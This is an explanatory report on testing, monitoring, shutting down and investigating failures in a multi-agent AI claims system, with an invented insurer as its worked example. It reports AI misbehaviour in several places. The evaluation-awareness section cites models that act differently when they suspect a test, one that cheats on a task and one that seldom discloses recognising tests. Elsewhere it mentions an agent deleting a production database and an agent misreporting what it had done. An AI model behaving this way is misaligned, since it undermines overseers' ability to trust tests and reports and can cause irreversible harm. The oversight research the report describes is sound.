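The calculation for the fraud-check agent's wrongful holds also works for the whole system. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the insurer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. At 1,000 claims a day, a 0.1% rate would still mean one wrong decision a day on average. To test for overspending the reserve, each run has to cover a whole day, so 3,000 runs would simulate more than eight years of work.

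A single failure raises the number of runs required to about 4,700. If engineers fix the cause, the system has changed, and strictly speaking the count must restart.

More agents also mean more interactions to test. A system of *k* agents has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six agents and 190 for twenty. Testing each pair separately to the 0.1% standard would take 45,000 runs for six agents and 570,000 for twenty. One run can cover many pairs, so fewer runs are needed, but testers have to record which pairs interacted. If two agents met in only 40 of 3,000 clean runs, testers can only put that pair's failure rate below about 7%. Some failures occur only when three agents interact, and twenty agents form 1,140 groups of three.

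The 3/*n* bound also assumes independent runs and a constant failure rate, so it no longer holds when the insurer changes even one agent's model.

Runs that share memory may not be independent. Suppose the insurer does 3,000 runs in 30 batches of 100, and the runs in each batch share a notes file. A single note could cause failures throughout a batch if it is false, or prevent them if it is good. In the worst case, the insurer has only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Clearing the memory before every run restores independence but hides failures that build up over weeks, so the insurer also needs some long runs.

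When agents adapt to one another, their failure rate can change over time. For example, if the assessment agent learns from recent payouts, a first week without failures is little evidence of how it will perform in its tenth week.

When a test produces no failures, the insurer should apply the safety factor to the upper bound on the failure rate, because multiplying the observed rate of zero still gives zero. With a factor of five, 3,000 runs without a failure support a rate below 0.5%, and getting back to 0.1% takes 15,000 runs. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues consider deliberate faults and adversarial tests more useful than endless repetition under normal conditions.

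### What engineers can prove

Tests only sample a system's behaviour. Formal verification proves mathematically that a precise description of the system can never reach a forbidden state. One common method is model checking, in which a program works through every possible order of events.

The two payment agents compete for the last €500 of the reserve, each with a €400 claim. Each agent reads the balance and then pays, so these four steps can occur in six orders. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the second reads a balance too low to cover its claim. In the other four, both agents read the balance before either pays, and they overspend the reserve by €300. If reading and paying are only milliseconds apart, a tester could process thousands of claims without seeing this happen. A model checker would find all four unsafe orders. It could also confirm that the agents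 can't overspend if a program checks the balance and sets the money aside in a single step, because only two orders then remain and both are safe.

Engineers can write such a proof without predicting what a language model will write, by describing each agent as a component that may send any message its permissions allow, at any time. If no payment can come before an approval even then, the rule holds however badly the agents behave. Engineers can use the same approach to prove that the intake agent cannot reach the bank connection, that no claim closes during a fraud hold, and that no new payment starts after a stop command.

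The number of cases grows quickly with the number of agents. Eight agents with five possible states each have 390,625 combinations, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Verifying the small programs around the agents is therefore usually more practical than verifying the whole system. A proof also applies only to the description of the system, so it fails if the real software differs from that description.

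Developers cannot prove that an agent will judge free text correctly, because nobody has an exact definition of the right answer for every customer letter. If a customer writes that "water came through the ceiling", the assessment agent has to decide whether this was a burst pipe, which the policy covers, or a slow leak, which it doesn't.

*Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) similarly separates automatic reactions, explicit rules, and general principles that may conflict. The insurer's permissions and shutdown conditions are explicit rules, which suit formal methods well. Fairness to a customer with an unusual claim is a general principle, and the insurer can only gather evidence about it from tests and expert review.

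### When agents suspect a test

Test results are useful only if agents behave similarly after release, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

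Suspecting a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and when it does, the change can be for better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. Those that guessed correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose did. The test situations matched the real ones only approximately.

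Other evidence points the opposite way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark.

It is also hard to tell how often a model has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has since looked at models' internal activity as well. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company reported awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but did not report the direction or size of that influence.

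So for the insurer, 3,000 clean runs may put an upper limit on the failure rate only for agents that suspect a test. Failed runs are still strong evidence of a problem. In reconstructions of the UK incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count harmful behaviour as an alignment failure even if the model suspected a simulation.

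The insurer can make its tests harder to recognise by using past claims and consistent tool results. A simulated bank that confirms a payment before the agent has sent it would reveal the test. The insurer can also tell the agents different things about the purpose of a run and see whether their decisions change. Comparing sandbox results with the pilot checks this more directly, although agents may suspect a test there too. A program that blocks overspending works whether or not the agents suspect a test, which is another reason to enforce the most important limits outside the agents.

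### Turning the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as rail and nuclear power have long used them. The argument starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller ones, each with its evidence and assumptions. The insurer's overall claim might be that its agents are safe enough to pay household claims of up to €400 without a person's confirmation. It could rest on four others:

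- Payments can't exceed the reserve. The evidence is a proof and repeated trials, on the assumption that agents have no other route to the money.
- The system wrongly refuses at most 1 in 200 honest claims. The evidence comes from the sandbox and the pilot, on the assumption that future claims will be similar.
- One fault doesn't spread to other claims. The evidence is fault injection, on the assumption that the testers chose the right faults.
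- Staff will notice and stop a failure in time, which requires separate tests of the people who review the agents' work.

Writing this down exposes gaps that can be missed in a folder of test results. For example, a reviewer who checks the assumption that future claims will be similar to those in the pilot may find that the pilot took place in a region without floods.

With several agents, the argument is weakest where it combines results from different parts. Suppose the assessment agent approves 1% of false claims and the fraud-check agent misses 5%. Multiplying these rates suggests that only 0.05% of false claims get past both. But if both agents run on the same model, the fraud-check agent might miss every false claim that the assessment agent approves. The true figure would then be 1%, twenty times higher. Developers can find out which figure is closer only by testing the two agents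 together.

The insurer's claim that it has found all the serious hazards is almost as weak, because no test can cover every combination of agents, memories and inputs. There is also no established way to measure what share of those combinations a test has covered. Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that must be filled for their recommended controls to work. The insurer can at least ask a team that didn't build the system to try to disprove each part of the argument.

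When a model can tell it is being tested, its test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic responds by keeping other lines of argument alongside its behavioural tests. The insurer can do the same by relying on enforced limits for the reserve and on test results to assess the agents' judgement.

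A safety case applies only to the system that the insurer tested. It should list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model, a new tool, a different order of agents or a higher payment limit. Software can prevent some of these changes. For example, if the tests covered up to six payment agents, the software should stop the orchestrator from starting a seventh.

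## Monitoring and stopping the system in operation

The insurer's safety case depends on assumptions that may stop being true once the system handles real claims. A flood can bring claims unlike any in the pilot, and the agents' shared notes can accumulate mistakes that the tests were too short to produce. Principle 6 covers a system's whole operational lifetime, so the insurer has to monitor the agents for as long as they run and be able to stop them.

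Monitoring works as a loop. Software collects signals, compares them with the system's normal values (the baseline) and raises an alert when the difference is too large. A person or a fixed rule then decides what to do, and the insurer contains the problem. The system returns to service once somebody has dealt with the cause.

### Signals and baselines

The insurer needs signals from single agents, from handoffs and from the system as a whole. The table gives an invented example of each.

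| Level | Signal | Normal value | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tool calls by the assessment agent per claim | 4 to 9 | At 60, the agent is probably repeating a step without getting anywhere. |
| Handoff | Claim records that give the date of damage as "unknown" | About 6% | At 1%, the intake agent may have started making dates up. |
| System | Claims decided in a week, as a share of claims received | 95% to 105% | At 70%, the agents may be passing the same claims back and forth. |

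Some failures appear only in the system's totals. Suppose the assessment agent returns every claim that lacks a photograph, and the intake agent marks each one complete and sends it back. Both agents finish their tasks quickly and every form is valid, so each agent's figures look better than usual, even though fewer customers get an answer.

Slow changes are also hard to find in individual decisions, because each decision looks normal beside the ones before it. If the assessment agent uses recent payouts as a guide, the average payout might rise by 1% a week, which adds up to 30% in half a year. An alert set at 5% above the average of the previous four weeks would never go off, because each new week is only about 2.5% above that average. With a fixed baseline from the pilot, the same alert would go off in the fifth week. But a fixed baseline also produces false alarms when repair prices rise,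 so the insurer should use both baselines.

The period a signal covers also matters. Suppose the system normally refuses 2% of claims, or 20 out of 1,000 a day. Chance often moves the daily count by four or five, so the insurer sets the daily alert at 34. If the refusal rate rises to 2.5%, the daily count will reach 34 only about once in 20 days. A four-week total would almost certainly reveal the change, with about 700 refusals instead of 560, but by then the system would have refused about 140 extra customers.

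Where possible, signals should come from outside the agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used a web-browsing agent to order a pizza. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The insurer should therefore count payments using the bank's records, not the payment agents' reports.

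Reid and colleagues suggest checking the data at each handoff with fixed rules or with a separate model that flags implausible results. Unlike a fixed rule, a model can detect that a repair quote doesn't match the photographs. But UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

The agents' written reasoning is another useful signal, though an imperfect guide to what a model does. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI study from December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

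### From alert to decision

IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may require pausing the agent until a person has reviewed the alert, and a catastrophic failure may require shutting down the system and using a fallback.

Suppose four payment agents send seven payments to one bank account within an hour. Each payment is below the €400 limit and no agent makes more than two, so only the total looks odd. The software blocks further payments to that account and alerts the manager on duty. If the account belongs to a repair firm that worked for seven neighbours, the manager lifts the block after a few minutes' delay. If it belongs to a fraudster, the block limits the insurer's loss to those seven payments. Narrow responses like this can be automatic because a false alarm does little harm.

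If the manager doesn't answer, the block should stay in place. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when nobody is available to approve it, or when an agent tries something that no approval rule covers.

### How many reviewers the agents need

Suppose the insurer expands to 20 agents, each taking 30 consequential actions an hour, such as approving an amount or refusing a claim. At two minutes each, checking all 600 actions would take 1,200 minutes, which requires 20 reviewers every hour. If software sends only the riskiest 5% to people, one reviewer can check those 30 actions in an hour. But that reviewer would have no spare time, and any break or sudden rush would create a queue, so in practice the insurer needs a second reviewer.

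Suppose a system takes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer checks only the riskiest 5%. The other 570 actions go ahead unchecked. If 1% of all actions are wrong, there are six errors an hour. If the sorting puts three of those among the riskiest 5%, even a perfect reviewer would miss the other three. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors they see would stop about one of the six, and the other five would take effect.

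Missed errors also tend to be of particular kinds. If the software sorts by amount, reviewers won't see that an agent overpays every small claim by €20. If a model estimates the risk, it may rate its own typical mistakes as safe. The insurer can partly correct this by adding a random 1% of the unchecked actions to the queue, or about 46 in an eight-hour day. With three errors an hour among the 570 unchecked actions, the sample would contain one error roughly every four days. That won't stop many errors, but over several months it gives a rough estimate of how many get through.

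Approval rules based on the type of action can miss a risky variation on a routine one. IMDA's framework includes a case study of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent. A developer can permanently approve a routine command, such as one that fetches documentation. If a later command follows the same pattern but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

The main argument for sorting actions by risk is cost. If a check takes two minutes of a reviewer's time and costs €2, an average error costs €400, and the reviewer catches 40% of errors, checks pay for themselves when more than 1.25% of the checked actions are wrong. In the example, 10% of the riskiest actions are wrong but only about 0.5% of the rest, so checking the rest would lose money. However, this calculation counts only the insurer's costs and leaves out the thousands of euros a customer may lose when the system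 refuses a valid claim.

### What reviewers catch

A catch rate of 40% is consistent with recent experiments. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

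Knowledge of the subject helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six members, respectively. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. This suggests that the insurer should choose reviewers who know claims well, even if they have never worked with agents.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed scores that three AI agents had given to teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct scores. They often noticed a problem without acting on it, and they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one. The insurer's review screen should therefore require a decision, because a reviewer's doubts alone don't stop a payment.

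Neither experiment involved professional claims reviewers, who have more at stake but also far more cases to check. Their work exposes them to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, and to fatigue from repeated approvals.

Better displays may not eliminate automation bias. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often pointed to the reasonable process behind it. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a study, 12 participants found errors faster with the new display but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than with the old display.

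Sending more cases to human reviewers could make a system less safe because of fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 50 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to 20%. When the reviewer received all 125 actions in the set, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 22% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 72% of actions, even counting the dangerous actions that nobody reviewed. The result depends on the assumed decline, which Turan did not measure in real people, so the insurer can't use it to work out how many cases its own reviewers can handle.

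The two minutes allowed for each check may also be too short. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts with planted errors. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one line of the original accounts, 48% with three lines and 100% with nine. People may behave differently, but they also can't find an error in a document they haven't opened. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking the riskiest 5% takes five reviewers instead of one.

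Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or wait for more reviewers. The number of reviewers on duty then limits how fast the agents can work, so the insurer has to accept delays after a storm or pay for extra staff.

### Planting errors in the review queue

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides and fast responses can be signs that reviewers are approving without thinking. But few overrides can also mean that the agents are doing well. To tell the difference, the insurer needs to know how many errors were in the queue, which it can do by planting some.

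A program adds invented claims with known errors to the reviewers' queue, such as a €1,050 quote recorded as €10,500. Reviewers know that tests take place but not which claims are tests. The payment program has to block payment of any test claim that a reviewer approves. If one claim in 50 is a test, a reviewer who checks 240 claims a day gets about five tests a day, or roughly 100 a month. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

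The planted errors should vary in difficulty, because an insurer that plants only obvious ones will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of errors when the score was off by four points but only 29% when it was off by two.

Frequent tests can also change the behaviour they measure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. If the effect is real, planted errors usefully keep reviewers alert for a short time, but the test results will overstate how well reviewers perform when they have not seen an error recently.

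Reid and colleagues also suggest using past cases. Experienced staff first establish the right answer to each case, taking as much time as they need. The insurer then compares those answers with what reviewers decide under their normal workload. Telling reviewers their results may also help. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

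### Stopping one agent or all of them

A reviewer who finds a serious error needs to be able to do more than reject one claim. The options Reid and colleagues list are stopping an agent, pausing the whole process, withdrawing access to tools, reversing actions that haven't yet taken effect and switching to manual work.

Pausing one agent causes the least disruption, but the other agents must handle its absence correctly. If the insurer pauses the fraud-check agent, claims have to wait for it or go to a person, as they should when that agent fails.

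Stopping the whole system takes several steps, and the order matters:

1. The payment program refuses all new payments. This works immediately, even if some agents are still running.
2. The orchestrator stops assigning tasks and starting sub-agents.
3. The shutdown command passes to every sub-agent, and from each of them to any sub-agents it has started.
4. A program outside the agents checks its register of running agents and shuts down any that haven't stopped.
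5. Staff check with the bank what happened to each payment that was in progress.

The fourth step is necessary because a crashed orchestrator can't pass on a command. Its sub-agents become orphans, which continue working unsupervised. Suppose the orchestrator crashes and nobody notices, so the payment program remains open. An orphaned payment agent that makes three payments a minute, each of up to €400, could pay out up to €1,200 a minute. The payments may all have valid approvals and still be wrong if the assessment agent has been approving the wrong amounts.

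Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent shut down automatically after a time limit. With a limit of ten minutes, the orphan could pay out at most €12,000. A spending cap of €2,000 would stop it after five of the largest payments. The insurer can renew the time limit for long tasks, but only while the orchestrator is still working. Capping the number of sub-agents and the rate at which they call services limits the total damage if several become orphans together.

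### What the insurer can undo

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state that worked. It requires checkpoints, which are saved copies of the claims database, the agents' memories and their shared notes. The insurer can use them to remove a false note or restore a claim's status. It should restore all three together, because an agent that copied the false note into its memory could otherwise write it back to the shared notes.

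Rollback can't recover money that has left the bank. IMDA classes payments as irreversible actions, along with sending messages and permanently deleting data. The insurer can ask the bank to recall a payment, but the recipient may already have spent the money. It can send a correction after a wrongful refusal, but the customer may already have borrowed money for the repair. Deleted data can be restored only if there is a copy the agents can't reach. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database.

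Rollback can also create new errors. Suppose the agents start making mistakes at 13:00 and the insurer stops them at 15:00. If the insurer restores the database from 13:00, it loses the record of every payment made since then. After a restart, those claims look unpaid, so the agents try to pay them again. The bank connection blocks repeated payment numbers only if its own list of used numbers wasn't rolled back too. Staff should therefore update the restored database from the bank's records before restarting any agent.

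The insurer can make more mistakes reversible by holding approved payments for two hours before sending them. Staff could then cancel a wrong payment without the recipient's help, and most customers would hardly notice the delay.

While the system is down, people have to handle the roughly 1,000 claims that arrive each day. IMDA warns that staff can lose the knowledge to do this when agents take over routine work. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people, partly to maintain those skills. If the insurer still has ten assessors who can each decide 20 claims a day, they can handle 200 of the 1,000, so the insurer should decide in advance which claims come first, such as those from families who can't live in their homes.

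Before restarting the system, the insurer should fix or block the cause of the failure and add the failure to its tests. It can then restart under the pilot's conditions, with claims from one region and a person confirming each payment, and remove those limits as the signals return to normal.

### Changes that require new tests

A monitoring baseline applies to a particular version of the system. IMDA recommends defining which events trigger a review, including changes to a model or tool, changes in the business or the law, and a decline in performance. The table gives reasonable minimum responses for the insurer.

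| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model behind any agent | Repeat the system-level tests and the pilot. |
| A reworded instruction | Test that agent and every agent that uses its output, then run a shorter test of the whole system. |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Repeat the hazard analysis for the new links, then the system-level tests. |
| A higher payment limit | Revise the safety case and start with a person confirming payments above the old limit. |
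| A new type of claim, or an unexplained change in refusals | Have experienced assessors decide a sample of recent claims again, and pause the affected claims if the results differ. |

The insurer should base the level of review for a change on what the agent can affect. IMDA suggests that minor changes, such as refining a prompt, may need only a light review, while a new model may need a full one. That is sensible for an agent that drafts internal emails, but in a system of connected agents, the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effects. If the insurer changes "hold unusual claims" to "hold claims that look unusual", the fraud-check agent might hold twice as many, and the reviewers' queue would double.

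Some outside changes come without notice, such as a supplier's update to a model. The insurer can ask for a model version that will not change, if the supplier offers one. It can also run the same 200 test claims every night and investigate when more decisions than usual differ from the night before.

Engineers often release a change gradually so that a fault affects few customers. With several agents, a gradual release can hide a fault that appears only when most of them have changed. For example, the bank began rejecting payments only after a third payment agent had sped up. The insurer therefore has to test the new version on all four payment agents in the sandbox before any of them uses it on real claims.

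## Establishing why a failure happened

When a customer complains or a manager stops the system, somebody has to find out what went wrong. Principle 7 requires that this be possible, but the log may lack the information needed to identify the cause. Even a complete log may have so many steps that nobody finds the one that mattered. The harm may also have had no single decisive step, in which case an investigator who looks for one will blame the wrong agent.

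### What the log has to contain

Suppose a storm breaks a customer's garden fence. She sends a repair quote for €310 and mentions on the second page of her letter that her neighbour's insurer is paying half. The insurer owes her €155, but its agents pay €310. This is the invented log for her claim, number 5206:

| Time | Who acted | Input | Output | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Intake agent 2 (model A, instructions 14) | Letter, repair quote | Claim record: fence, €310. Note: neighbour's insurer pays half (letter, page 2) | Orchestrator, task 1 |
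| 10:02:15 | Handoff program (version 6) | Claim record | Assessment form: fence, €310. Notes: none | Claims software |
| 10:02:52 | Assessment agent 1 (model A, instructions 9) | Assessment form, policy | Proposal to pay €310 | Orchestrator, task 2 |
| 10:03:10 | Fraud-check agent 1 (model B, instructions 11) | Assessment form, photographs | No hold | Orchestrator, task 3 |
| 10:03:20 | Final check (version 4) | Letter, quote, proposal | Passed: one item claimed, one item covered | Claims software |
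| 10:03:31 | Payment program (version 3) | Proposal, results of both checks | €310 set aside | Director of claims, standing approval up to €400 |
| 10:03:34 | Payment agent 3 (model A, instructions 5) | Claim number | €310 paid, with the bank's confirmation | Payment program, permission for this claim |

The mistake was in the handoff program, which is ordinary software rather than an agent. Version 6 drops any note longer than 200 characters, so the intake agent's note about the shared cost never reached the assessment agent, which proposed the full amount. An investigator who saw only the outputs would probably blame the assessment agent for ignoring the note, but its inputs show that the note was missing.

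To support an investigation like this, a log needs:

- the task and the original documents, or a reference to them
- everything each agent received, including its instructions, messages from other agents and the contents of shared files
- everything each agent produced, including tool calls and their results
- actions that the software refused
- the version of every model, instruction, tool and program
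- the identity of each running agent
- the person, agent or rule that authorised each step, and the limits of that authority.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded most of these fields for 220 failed runs of three AI systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events, but lets the provider choose most of the fields.

Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity and credential, even when several copies share a design. If four payment agents use the same credential, the bank's records will show a single payer, and nobody can tell which agent sent a wrong payment or stop that one alone. The log also needs to record when each copy started and what started it.

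The software follows a claim from one agent to another by giving every step the claim's trace number and the number of the step that led to it. The steps then form a tree with the orchestrator's first action at its root. Engineers already use monitoring tools that arrange runs this way. But the tree doesn't show how agents affect each other through shared files. If the assessment agent relies on a false note that another agent wrote while handling a different claim, the cause is in a different tree. The log should therefore also record which version of a shared file each agent read and which step wrote that version.

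### Evidence that an agent can't alter

A log is poor evidence if the agents under investigation, or the staff responsible for them, can edit it. A program outside the agents should write it, and the insurer can make later changes detectable with a chain of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different one. For each log entry *e<sub>n</sub>*, the program calculates

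*h<sub>n</sub>* = *H*(*e<sub>n</sub>*, *h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

where *H* is the hash function and *h*<sub>*n*−1</sub> is the previous entry's hash. If somebody changes the 10:02:15 entry from version 6 to version 5, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it.

Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. To guard against this, the insurer can send the latest hash to an outside party every hour. If anyone then rewrites an older entry, the chain won't match the outside copy. Such a log is tamper-evident, meaning it reveals changes but doesn't prevent them. It also can't reveal that an entry was false when the program wrote it, or that the program left something out.

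Records that other systems keep can fill some of those gaps. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on the logs of the system that an agent acts on, because the agent doesn't write them, and treating the agent's own account as a claim, not as evidence. Mitiga has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the advice is sound. For payments, the logs to rely on are again the bank's records.

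The assessment agent's own account of claim 5206 could easily mislead. If an investigator asked why it ignored the neighbour's insurance, the agent might reply that it considered the point and decided that the policy covered the full amount, even though the log proves that it had no information about the neighbour. A language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and here it would have learned of the neighbour's insurance from the question. Reasoning that the agent wrote while it was working is more useful because no investigator's question could have influenced it, but it is still an imperfect guide to what the model did.

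### The privacy cost

Complete logs contain a lot of personal information. Each agent's input repeats much of what earlier agents received, so a letter that mentions an illness might appear in the log five times. The insurer can instead store the letter once, in the claims file, and put a reference and the letter's hash in the log. Engineers can then study most failures without reading customers' letters, and an investigator can request an original when needed.

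This also lets the insurer delete the letter when it no longer has a reason to keep it, without breaking the chain of hashes. Short items such as account numbers need extra protection, because anyone with the log could hash every possible number until one matched. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

If a customer complains after the insurer has deleted the letter, the hash can confirm that her own copy is genuine, but it can't recreate the letter if nobody kept a copy. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to settle conflicts between preserving evidence and minimising personal data before an incident. For example, the insurer could keep the documents for refused claims until the customer can no longer appeal, and delete those for correctly paid claims sooner.

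### When information is missing

Chen and colleagues measured how much a missing input matters. They gave an AI agent the logs of failed runs and the correct answer to the original task, then asked it to identify the responsible agent and the step at which failure became inevitable. They then removed the inputs, the description of the system, or both.

| What the log contained | Right agent | Right step |
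|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Accuracy at identifying the responsible agent fell less, probably because the agents' roles already provide a clue. Chen and colleagues also examined an older collection of 184 failures that contained only the agents' outputs. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the cause, and better analysis would not help because the software had not saved the necessary information.

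Even with a complete log, the AI agent picked the right step only 30% of the time. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step and test a correction raised its accuracy to only 33%.

### When the decisive step is hard to find

Most research on this problem uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent *i* makes a mistake at step *t*. Replace the mistake with a correct action, keep all the earlier steps, and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new run *τ*<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

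*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>) = 0

In other words, correcting it would have turned failure into success. If a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

In claim 5206, the decisive step under this definition is the handoff program's omission at 10:02:15. The definition refers to agents, but it works equally well for a program. Chen and colleagues instead place the decisive step where a later component misses the mistake, if that component has the job of catching it. So if the final check were responsible for shared costs, the failure would belong to the final check under their rule and to the handoff program under the first definition. An insurer that counts failures by component has to use one rule consistently, or its figures will mean little. The choice matters less for repairs, because the engineers should fix both components.

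Testing a suspected cause takes more than one corrected run, since agents don't always act the same way twice. The insurer could run the assessment 20 times with the missing note restored and 20 times without it. If the agent proposes €155 in 19 of the runs with the note and in none of the others, the missing note is very likely the cause. The insurer has to do this while the same model is still available. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 also raised the difficulty of reproducing AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

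Investigators can't rerun every step of a long log, so they need a way to choose the steps likely to have caused the failure. To find out whether language models could do this, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

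The best method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for steps, a different one, found the right step in 14.2%. Both used GPT-4o. Accuracy has risen a lot since then. Newer models are better at reading logs, and three of the newer methods also follow the flow of information from step to step:

- Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, first map which steps used information from which earlier steps. They then trace each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects, and ask a model which error was decisive.
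- Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, examine how each agent used what it received, to separate agents that introduced an error from those that passed one on. In one of their examples, a program correctly found that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer.
- Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, have one AI agent turn the log into a map of influences. A second agent follows the map backwards and checks it against the original log.

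The table gives each study's best results.

| Study | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Who&When, all systems | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all systems | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, generated systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, generated systems | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | 63.8% | 29.3% |
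| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Newer models account for much of the improvement. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o found the right step in 13.5% of the generated systems' failures when it just read the whole log without being given the task's answer. Claude Opus 5 found it in 46.4% in the same way, and the method of Bakish and colleagues raised this only to 55.2%. Guo and colleagues' method raised their result from 50.0% to 54.0%. Deng and colleagues' method made more difference, raising their best result across all the systems from 17.9% to 52.7% with the same model.

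The 80.3% is much less impressive than it looks because Who&When Pro consists of runs in which researchers planted an error, and planted errors are easier to find. A model that was simply given the whole log and asked for the decisive step identified it in 69.7% of those runs, but in only 17.9% of the natural failures in Who&When. Guo and colleagues also found that Magentic-One's log of its own instructions revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs, and they removed this clue before their tests.

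Length explains part of the gap between the generated systems and Magentic-One. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports that the generated systems' logs average 8.7 steps and Magentic-One's 51.6. An ordinary household claim has seven steps, so it is closer to the generated systems, the easier group. But if a false note affects claims for a week, the relevant log could run to thousands of steps, far more than any log in these tests. Even in LongRCA, a newer collection of 1,140 failures, the logs average 156 steps.

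Failures in multi-agent runs also seem harder to diagnose than those in single-agent runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro from its tests because methods already score close to the maximum on them.

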